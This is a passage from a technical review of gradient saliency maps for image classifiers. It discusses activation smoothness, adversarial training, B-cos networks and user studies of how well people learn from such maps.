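A higher $\beta$ brings the activation closer to a ReLU. The networks were small convolutional networks without residual connections or batch normalisation, trained on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet, used at two image sizes). Over ten runs for each dataset, the average expected frequency rose as the activation approached a ReLU.

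This is good evidence that sharp ReLUs contribute to speckle, because the networks had the same design and training settings. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy, because ReLU networks train more easily and would otherwise have had an advantage. For Imagenette, that accuracy was only 60%. When they let training continue for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks were less accurate and the trend in the speckle was less clear.

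Batch normalisation also generally increased the high frequencies considerably, and residual connections increased them slightly. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the result for residual connections seems to conflict with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that these connections reduce shattering. Both results could be right, because shattering is different from speckle within one map. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the expected frequency was slightly lower with ReLUs than with GELUs (0.239 compared with 0.248), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

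### Does the explanation gap measure faithfulness?

If a map shows the gradient of a surrogate $\tilde f$ instead of the network $f$, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx.$$

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For most methods, nobody has written down the surrogate, so the measured gap is instead the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the gradient map and the new map. The table shows the expected frequency for Imagenette, multiplied by 10,000, with the measured gap in brackets.

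| Map | ReLU network | Smooth network ($\beta = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) |

The definition compares two gradients pixel by pixel, but the measured gap compares only one number from each map. Suppose a row of four pixels has gradients of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Moving each value one pixel to the right, and the last one to the front, gives 0, 4, 2 and 1. The squared difference between the two rows is 22, but their expected frequency is the same, so the measured gap is zero. Reversing the sign of every gradient also gives a gap of zero, although the map would then show every effect in the wrong direction.

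Shifting or rotating a map doesn't affect the measure, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. That is useful for describing texture, but a shifted map can mark the wrong pixels, and then it is not faithful. They also report that the expected frequency had a very small standard deviation. If it barely differs between photographs, the gradient map of an unrelated photograph would also have a gap near zero.

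For the ReLU network, the maps from integrated gradients are about as speckled as the gradient maps, with a gap of only 0.007 compared with 0.104 for SmoothGrad. This small gap doesn't show that the two kinds of map agree on which pixels matter. Integrated gradients multiply by the image and describe the change in the score from a reference, while SmoothGrad, despite its larger gap, still gives the slope of a blurred version of the same score.

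However, the zero for guided backpropagation on the smooth network may be correct. Common guided backpropagation software changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and the smooth network has none, so the program may have returned the unmodified gradient.

To justify the substitute, Mehrpanah and colleagues show that it grows or shrinks at the same rate as the quantity it replaces in extreme cases of a simplified model. It could do that and still be a poor measure of that quantity, so a large measured gap shows that a map differs from the gradient map, but a gap near zero doesn't show that the two are similar.

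Even the exact gap would measure only how faithfully a map reflects the network's response to very small changes. The soft pullback would have a positive gap whenever its softening changed the map, yet it predicted the effect of replacing patches much better than the gradient did.

The smooth network's own gradient map has about half the expected frequency of the ReLU network's map, and its gap is exactly zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that explanations can be made smoother without compromising faithfulness. This is true for the smooth network, because the map shows that network's gradient. But the smooth network is a different classifier with different weights, so its map can't explain why the original ReLU network chose its answer.

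## Experiments that train networks for readable gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues got clearer gradient maps by training networks with smoother units. Other researchers change the training objective or redesign the network's basic unit.

### Penalising small effects that add up

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst version of each image within a fixed limit $\epsilon$:

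$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct class and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The program first searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient for several steps, and then updates the weights using the altered image.

If the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ and each input can move by up to $\epsilon$, the worst change lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the earlier classifier with 150,528 weights of ±0.01, a change of one shade per input could lower the score by 5.9. Training can only reduce this drop by shrinking many weights.

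*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows what this does to a classifier, using an example in which the class is 1 or −1. One strong input equals the class 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak inputs is noise with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the class. A single weak input is barely better than guessing, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Shifting every weak input by 0.06 against the class reverses the sign of its mean, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

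A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without the shift. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy on altered ones. The gradient of the accurate classifier is spread over 10,000 inputs, while the gradient of the robust one has a single non-zero entry. The robust classifier is easier to read because it ignores all the other inputs, which also makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

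A gradient penalty works more directly, by adding $\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ to the loss. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the sum of two neighbouring pixels but by only 0.01 in the difference between those pixels. Weights of $(1,1)$ separate the classes by 1 and have a squared length of 2. Weights of $(100,-100)$ separate them equally well, but their squared length is 20,000. The penalty therefore strongly favours the first pair over the second, whose opposite signs would appear as speckle in a signed map. Adversarial training also strongly favours the first pair, because changing each pixel by 0.01 can move its score by only 0.02, compared with 2 for the second.

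The two methods can favour different inputs. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, a score that averages 1 for the positive class requires a gradient of length 0.33 if it uses the weak inputs and 1.1 if it uses the strong one, so a squared penalty would favour the weak inputs. Adversarial training can also limit the overall length of the change instead of the change to each input. For a weighted sum, this penalises the length of the gradient. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports a matching difference in trained networks. Limiting the change to each input produced sparse but discontinuous gradients, and limiting the overall length produced smoother, less sparse ones.

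### Gradients that resemble the object

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with and without adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with no processing except clipping and scaling. The maps from the standard networks looked like noise, while those from the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers judged this by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

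They also followed the gradient much further than in training, up to 50 times as far for the ImageNet photographs. The images altered using adversarially trained networks often looked like members of another class, while those altered using standard networks looked like noisy versions of the original. This adds to the evidence from single gradient maps by showing that following the gradient over many steps leads to recognisable changes.

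For the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is the gradient of the log-probability with its sign reversed. It therefore avoids Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit maps, which is that adding the same term to every logit can change the map.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers a partial explanation using a simple model with normally distributed classes and a linear classifier. In this model, robust training turns the classifier's gradient towards the line between the two class averages.

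The earlier suppressor example shows why that matters. Its inputs are $x_1 = z+\eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, so the class averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the line between them runs along $x_1$. The table shows the best weights for predicting $z$ by least squares with a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|^2$ when the noise $\eta$ is normal with variance 1.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | Accuracy |
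|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 98% |
| 9 | −0.1 | 87% |
| Towards infinity | 0 | 84% |

As the penalty grows, the weights approach the signal pattern $(1,0)$. A reader who assumes that a large weight marks an informative input is then less likely to be wrong, but the model loses accuracy because it no longer cancels the noise.

### Robustness to unnatural changes

Almost any list of 150,528 numbers, drawn as an image, looks like static. Natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) treats that part as a curved surface, or manifold. Small changes along the surface, such as making a dog's ear slightly longer, keep an image natural, while changes perpendicular to the surface, such as adding static, make the image unnatural.

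They call a network off-manifold robust if its output responds less to unnatural changes than to natural ones, and they prove that such a network's gradient lies close to the surface. Split the gradient $g$ into a part along the surface and a perpendicular part, $g_{\text{off}}$. Very small random noise of size $\sigma$ changes the output by about $g\cdot u$, where $u$ is the noise, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If we keep only the perpendicular part of the noise, the average is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The relative sensitivity to unnatural changes is therefore

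$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

which also measures how far the gradient points away from the surface. The proof is short because the two properties are nearly the same thing. What needs explaining is why robust training would produce either of them, given that its penalties treat all directions alike.

A gradient penalty is the sum of a penalty on the natural part of the gradient and a penalty on the unnatural part. Srinivas and colleagues argue that shrinking the natural part raises the loss, because the network needs that part to tell the training images apart, but shrinking the unnatural part does not raise it, because there are no training images in those directions.

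They also claim that the best possible classifier has zero gradient on any distractor, the part of an image whose values are independent of the class. Suppressors are an exception. In the example above, $x_2$ is a distractor because it is independent of the class, but the best classifier gives it as much weight as $x_1$. The claim needs a further condition, such as that the distractor is also independent of the informative part of the image.

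### Three regimes of robustness

To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the natural directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then added noise of a fixed size in natural or unnatural directions and measured how much the class probabilities changed.

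To measure how natural a gradient looks, they also used a diffusion model, an image generator that computes how to change a noisy image to make it more typical. They scored how similar each gradient looked to that change, using software designed to match human judgements of similarity. The results fell into three regimes.

| Regime | Response to unnatural changes | Response to natural changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's change |
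|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than to natural changes | Large | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than to natural changes | Still about as large | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The pattern was the same for all three methods. On small ImageNet pictures, adversarial training also made the gradients more similar to the diffusion model's change up to a point, and less similar beyond it. This supports the theory, which predicts both the rise in similarity and the loss of accuracy that follows when the penalty starts to suppress natural changes. However, Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

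The similarity score can't show that a map explains a classifier. The diffusion model's change doesn't depend on the classifier, so a map copied from that change would get a perfect score for every network. The change also covers the whole image, including any background that the classifier ignores.

In another, more direct experiment, they added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This fits the BlockMNIST results, where adversarial training removed the null block from the maps.

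### The nearest decision boundary

Wang and colleagues attribute the clearer maps to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it lies along the shortest path to a different answer. In a ReLU network, the nearest piece of the boundary may lie in another linear region with different weights.

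They show that the mismatch is limited if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose moving a distance $r$ from the input changes the gradient by at most $\lambda r$. Then the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that point. Robust training makes gradients more stable, which lowers $\lambda$.

If the two-input network from the proofs changes its answer when $s$ rises above 9, its gradient is $(1,3)$ at $(2,1)$ and $(-1,5)$ at the nearest boundary point, about 30 degrees apart. The gradient jumps by 2.83 at a distance of 0.71, so $\lambda$ is 4. The boundary is 1.57 away, so the guarantee allows a difference of 6.3, more than twice the actual 2.83. The result is not very informative for networks with abrupt kinks.

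Finding the exact nearest boundary is infeasible for large networks, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with several attacks that search for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer. They measured the distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the boundary point. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 59.9 for a standard network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it was 8.48 for the standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones.

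These drops exaggerate the effect because robust training also makes gradients smaller, which reduces the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. The maps must have kept their original sizes, since two gradients scaled to length one can't be more than 2 apart. The angle between the two gradients would be a better measure. Also, with several classes, the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two of them is the gradient of the difference between their logits, but Wang and colleagues used the gradient of a single logit.

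Closer agreement with the boundary gradient correlated with better localization of the object on two measures (0.40 and 0.46). The correlations on two other measures were −0.19 and 0.07.

A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular to its boundary everywhere and may still look like static, so being perpendicular isn't enough to make a map look like an object. The boundary account better explains why a robust network's gradient is informative about changes of answer, while off-manifold robustness better explains why it looks natural. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* connects the two by conjecturing that adversarial training makes the boundary less tilted relative to the surface of natural images, so that the shortest path across the boundary lies closer to that surface.

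### Sparser maps and lower accuracy

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training on three datasets. The table lists each result for standard training, then for adversarial training. The Gini index is 0 if every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 if a few pixels account for nearly all of the total. The deletion score is higher if removing the top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy faster.

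| Dataset | Accuracy | Gini index of the gradient | Deletion score of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The maps became much sparser on the first two datasets, but the deletion score hardly changed. By this test, the sparser maps ranked pixels about as well for their networks as the speckled maps did for the original networks. On Imagenette, the network lost a quarter of its accuracy and its maps became almost no sparser, even though training allowed each pixel to change by only one shade.

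Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. A second measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, got worse on all three datasets. That doesn't necessarily mean the maps changed more, because adversarial training also makes the logits change less, which raises the ratio.

Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal features improved both kinds of stability compared with adversarial training alone. It changed accuracy by less than half a point on the first two datasets and lowered it by another four points on Imagenette. People also rated the resulting maps more highly, but the ratings don't measure what people learned from the maps.

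### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the unit instead of the training data or the penalty. An ordinary unit can produce a large output either because its weights resemble the input or because they are large. The B-cos unit removes the second possibility:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^\top x \,\times\, |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector rescaled to length 1, $\cos(x, \hat w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input $x$ and the weights, and $B$ is a setting, usually about 2. The output can't exceed the length of $x$, and equals it only if the weights point in the same direction as the input.

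For the input $(4,3)$, which has length 5, weights of $(0.8, 0.6)$ give the maximum output of 5. With $B=2$, weights of $(1,0)$ give 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the noise-cancelling weights from the suppressor example, rescaled to $(0.71,-0.71)$, give only 0.1. Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit can't make up for a low output by using larger weights. Training rewards a high logit for the correct class, so it has to turn the weights of every layer towards the patterns that occur in that class. Böhle and colleagues call this alignment pressure, and a higher $B$ increases it.

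A B-cos layer can be written as a matrix times its input. Each row of the matrix is one unit's $\hat w$ multiplied by that unit's cosine factor. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x,$$

where $W(x)$ depends on the input. There are no biases in the layers, so the products of the weights in one row of $W(x)$ and the inputs add up to that class's output. This satisfies completeness, with nothing left over for a local bias.

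### Why the B-cos map is not the gradient

Unlike a ReLU's multiplier, the cosine factor changes whenever the direction of the input does, so the matrix $W(x)$ generally differs from the derivatives. For example, a unit with $B=2$, weights $(1,0)$ and input $(3,4)$ has an output of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Its row of $W(x)$ is $(0.6, 0)$, but its gradient is about $(0.98,-0.29)$. Raising the second input from 4 to 4.1 lowers the output to 1.77, consistent with the gradient, even though that input's weight in $W(x)$ is zero.

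Both lists add up to the output of 1.8. The row of $W(x)$ splits it into 1.8 and 0, and the gradient splits it into 2.95 and −1.15. The gradient's products add up because doubling the input doubles the output of a B-cos unit. An exact sum is therefore no reason to choose $W(x)$ over the gradient. Much like Golden's matrix for language models, $W(x)$ describes how the unit computed this output with its cosine factor held fixed, and it leaves out how that factor would change if the input changed.

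The two maps coincide only when $B=1$, because the cosine factor then disappears. Böhle and colleagues used this to isolate the effect of alignment. They trained otherwise similar networks on CIFAR-10 with $B$ from 1 to 2.5, where each unit output the larger of two B-cos values. As $B$ rose, the maps looked more like the objects and located them better. Accuracy was 93.5% at $B=1$, peaked at 93.8% at $B=1.25$ and fell to 92.4% at $B=2.5$.

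### Accuracy, localisation and newer versions

On ImageNet, converting four standard designs cost little accuracy.

| Design | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet-121 up to 74.4%. The extra calculations made training and use up to 60% slower.

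Böhle and colleagues tested localisation by arranging photographs of different classes in a three-by-three grid. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive value that fell on the correct photograph. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. The B-cos maps came close to a perfect score, and none of the usual explanation methods did as well on the standard networks. They used photographs that the network had classified confidently and correctly. A map can also score well by highlighting the right photograph without showing which part of it mattered.

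The published pictures also look good for reasons that have little to do with the decision. Böhle and colleagues give the network six colour channels, so the weights at each pixel can be shown as a colour, and they show only pixels that contribute positively. If a unit's weights matched an image perfectly, its map would be a copy of the image, so the useful information is in what the map leaves out. Still, the maps unexpectedly showed that several units inside one network respond to watermarks, which could help classify photographs if they are common in only some classes.

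*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) added normalisation layers without biases and extended the method to attention layers, which also multiply their input by a matrix. Its strongest networks exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models into B-cos models, and *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the method to image generation.

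Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, apply the B-cos method to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as the nodes. In one dataset, eight atoms in each molecule determine its class. They compared those atoms with the eight that each map ranked highest, and measured overlap as the number of atoms in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.96 for the B-cos maps and 0.83 for integrated gradients on an ordinary ReLU network. On two real chemical datasets, where the atoms that determine the class aren't known, the B-cos networks had lower F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms (0.72 compared with 0.80, and 0.73 compared with 0.79).

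Groß and colleagues point out that matching the known atoms measures how plausible an explanation is, not whether it is faithful. For faithfulness, they rely on the exact sum. The comparison also involves two different networks, so part of the gap may come from what each network learned rather than how it was explained.

### Which network the map explains

An adversarially trained ReLU network is still a ReLU network, so its gradient is exact within each linear region, like the original network's. Retraining makes the gradient map easier to read by changing the function it describes. In Bhusal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the two networks' accuracies differ by 10.4 percentage points, so the networks must give different answers for at least 10.4% of the test images.

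Two classifiers can choose the same class but rely on different inputs. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the accurate classifier and the robust one usually agree, but the robust classifier's map marks only the strong input, which has zero weight in the accurate classifier. Someone who used this clear map to explain the accurate classifier would be wrong about every input.

The problem disappears if people use the retrained network for the decisions themselves. They have to accept lower accuracy, by one or two points for most of the B-cos image classifiers and by 10 to 25 points in Bhusal and colleagues' adversarial training. They also still have to check what the network relied on, because it can produce a dog-shaped map even when it relied on the dog's collar. Covering the collar and rerunning the same network would test that directly, provided the covered image still looks like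 a normal photograph.

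## Studies with people: what readers learn from gradient maps

A person may like a gradient map and still be unable to tell whether the network is faulty, whether its answer is right, or what it would answer for another photograph. Researchers have tested people on all three tasks. Predicting the network's answers is the closest test of readability, because someone who understands why a network gave one answer should be able to apply that reason to new images.

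### Rating the maps

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 people to rate gradient maps from networks with ordinary training, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a smoothing block. Inside a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The block blurs every feature map in the stack $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original stack:

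$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}(G_\sigma(A)).$$

The blur is meant to suppress abrupt differences between neighbouring positions, which would otherwise affect the gradient that reaches the pixels. Later layers can still use the fine detail because the sum includes the original stack.

The participants rated the maps from the smoothed networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. But someone can rate a map as sufficient and still be wrong about what the network relied on. Trust is also a poor measure of understanding. The smoothed network was much less accurate than the ordinary one on Imagenette, so trusting it more because of its cleaner maps would be a mistake.

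### Spotting a faulty model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave people a practical task that a map might help with. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predicted breeds, each with a map made using the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

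The participants judged a normal model and four kinds of fault:

- The last layer had random weights.
- The network had learned from random labels.
- The photographs showed breeds that were not in the training data.
- Every breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and blue sky for the Chihuahua.

Participants rejected the models with the first three faults mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. People can see that a network has mistaken a pug for a boxer without looking at a map, so these faults were a weak test of the maps.

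The background fault is a better test. Participants saw photographs with the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predicted breeds were probably mostly right. The table gives the average ratings.

| Map | Normal model | Model trained with telltale backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the faulty model much lower than the normal one. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With integrated gradients, the two models got similar ratings, which suggests that the odd backgrounds alone did not lower the ratings. The gradient maps probably helped people notice this fault, although some participants still recommended the faulty model.

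Adebayo and colleagues don't describe a group that judged the models without maps, so we don't know how much the maps helped. The participants also compared the maps with their own expectations, which would not reveal a network that relies on the wrong part of the dog. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task where they can't recognise the right answer themselves.

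The paper's statistics contain a small error. For the network trained on random labels, the paper gives SmoothGrad a median rating of 2 and a mean of 1.31. These can't both be right, because a median of 2 requires at least half of the ratings to be 2 or higher, which would make the mean at least 1.5. Either figure would still indicate a clear rejection.

Maps from very different networks can also look alike. Adebayo and colleagues used pictures of clothes to compare the gradient maps of a network trained on clothes with those of networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The maps scored between 0.57 and 0.70 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. But the correlation between their pixel rankings was practically zero, which a person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss.

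### A placebo explanation

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether people do better with real explanations than with meaningless ones. Their 796 participants, recruited online, compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate, which was always the New York model because the test listings came from New York.

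For each model, they saw a bar chart of the most important features, such as the number of bedrooms. Some charts showed SHAP values, and others showed explanations of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of weighted sum. A placebo group saw random importances. The table shows how often each group chose correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | 19 numeric features | With eight extra features | Overall |
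|---|---|---|---|
| Random importances | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, the placebo group did slightly better than the groups that saw the ridge and lasso explanations. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful information chose the model with the lower displayed error, even though the instructions warned against this. Choosing that way would have given the right answer for six of the ten examples with the extra features and five of the ten without them.

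The experiment used tables with named features, so it can't show how useful gradient maps are. But it does show why a score above 50% isn't enough to show that an explanation helps. Without the placebo group, researchers might have credited the lasso explanations with a benefit that random numbers also gave.

### Judging whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people and 11 machine learning experts to decide whether a network's answer was correct. The researchers had tried raw gradient and integrated gradient maps in a pilot study, but left both out of the main study as "too noisy to be useful".

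Every lay participant saw a photograph, the network's answer and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the other groups each saw one of the following as well:

- A Grad-CAM heat map, which is much coarser than a gradient map.
- An extremal perturbation map, which marks the areas that keep the class score as high as possible when the rest of the image is hidden.
- A heat map of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate program that ignores the classifier.
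- The three most similar training images from the predicted class.

The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The last third had small alterations that made the network give a wrong answer. The table shows how often people judged the answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
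| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heat maps did not differ statistically significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar training images than with the confidence score alone. On the altered dog photographs, both kinds of explanation tended to make people agree with the network's wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heat maps often marked a broad area of the dog's body without pinpointing a feature that could explain the answer.

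The study also estimated the results for ordinary ImageNet photographs, with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. An automatic rule that accepted every answer above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time. The groups with heat maps, including the group whose heat map did not depend on the classifier, beat the automatic rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points. A heat map can therefore help people judge an answer without showing anything about how the network reached it, perhaps by directing their attention to the object. People in that group also tended to reject more answers, which helps when the answers are wrong.

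Expertise did not obviously help people use the maps. The five experts given Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six given similar training images were right 76.7% of the time, but these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which integrated-gradient maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces. This is the closest evidence on gradient-based maps for a similar task.

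### Predicting the network's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn a network's rule from maps and apply it to new images. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed its checks, about 30 for each combination of task and map.

Each participant studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times, for 21 predictions in total. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could reveal the answer without helping anyone understand it. The network was wrong about half of the animal images, so people who just named the animal correctly would match its answer only half the time.

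There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the network separated two plant families, probably by details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Foxes:** a standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The usefulness score is people's accuracy with maps divided by the accuracy of a group without maps, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means no benefit. Asterisks mark the methods that were significantly better than no map.

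| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For leaves, people who had seen raw gradient maps averaged 84.8% over the three rounds, compared with 75.2% without maps, a difference of about two correct predictions out of 21. The map that ignores the network had almost no effect, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at. This is the best evidence here that people can learn something about a network from raw gradients.

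For huskies and wolves, the averages were 65.6% with gradient maps and 61.6% without. The gap was ten points in the last round, and each group had only about 30 people, so the maps may have given a real but modest benefit. For foxes, the averages were 60.0% and 59.9%, and none of the methods helped. The fox task is the closest to working out why a strong general classifier makes mistakes.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller study with 64 people who had a technical background. Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses special rules to pass the class score back through the layers, so they were not raw gradients either. For each of 14 photographs, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat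 or a horse. Half of the participants also saw maps for those 12 images, and half saw the network's scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference of less than one photograph out of 14 ($p = 0.045$). Showing the scores had no significant effect. Neither maps nor scores affected how confident people felt.

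People predicted the network's correct detections with 79.4% accuracy, but they did worse than guessing when the network missed an animal (36.7%) or detected one that wasn't there (46.9%). One reason is that they overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%.

The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the mistakes, 43.8% and 49.2%, apparently for the participants with maps. If so, the averages imply that those without maps scored about 30% and 45%, and both groups did equally well on correct detections. Nearly all the benefit of the maps would then have come from cases where the network made mistakes. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare these cases.

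The maps improved people's predictions only slightly, but had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people with maps named things that a map can highlight, such as legs, tails and outlines, in 83.9% of their answers. The figure was 54.6% for people without maps, who more often mentioned colour and background.

### Are the maps too complicated?

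Colin and colleagues tested whether the poor results could be explained by the maps being unfaithful. None of the three common faithfulness scores they used, including μFidelity, predicted which maps would help people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. The raw gradient gives the exact slope of the logit in all three tasks, but it clearly helped in only one.

Another proposed reason is that a map contains too many values. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from its compressed file size. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive, and complexity could not explain why every method failed for foxes. A gradient map has one value per pixel in every task, yet it helped with leaves, so the number of values can't be the only problem.

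Dinu and colleagues varied the number of features in their bar charts from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that this affected people's choices. They contrast this with a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people predicted a price model's output better when it had fewer features. Both results could be right, because predicting a price requires combining all the features, while choosing between two models may not. Both studies used far fewer than 150,528 values. A direct test would show people the same gradient with different numbers of pixels kept. If the gradient is dense, a map with fewer pixels would be easier to read but would leave out most of the network's response.

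### Pixels and larger features

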